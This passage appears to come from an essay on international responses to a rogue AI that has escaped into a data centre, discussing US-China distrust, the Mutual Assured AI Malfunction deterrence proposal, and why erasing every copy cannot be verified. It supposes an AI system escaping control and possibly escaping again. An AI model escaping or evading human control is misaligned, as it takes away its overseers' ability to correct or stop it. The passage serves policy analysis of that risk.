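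If Washington did not believe Beijing, it might attack the servers itself. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and others, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter attempts to gain dominance through superintelligence. The same threat could push a reluctant government to shut down an infected data centre. But during an escape, Chinese engineers might not be able to tell an American cyberattack from the work of the rogue AI.

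Each government could promise to forgo any advantage afterwards by erasing every copy of the AI and not using anything it had learned. After Germany's defeat, the allies kept the scientists and documents they had captured. The United States and Russia also kept their smallpox stocks, but those were in two known laboratories. A model can fit on portable equipment, and no inspector could prove that no copies were left.

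Both governments would know this from the start. A Chinese official who expected the Americans to keep a copy of the system would have a reason to keep one too, and the system might later escape again from either government.
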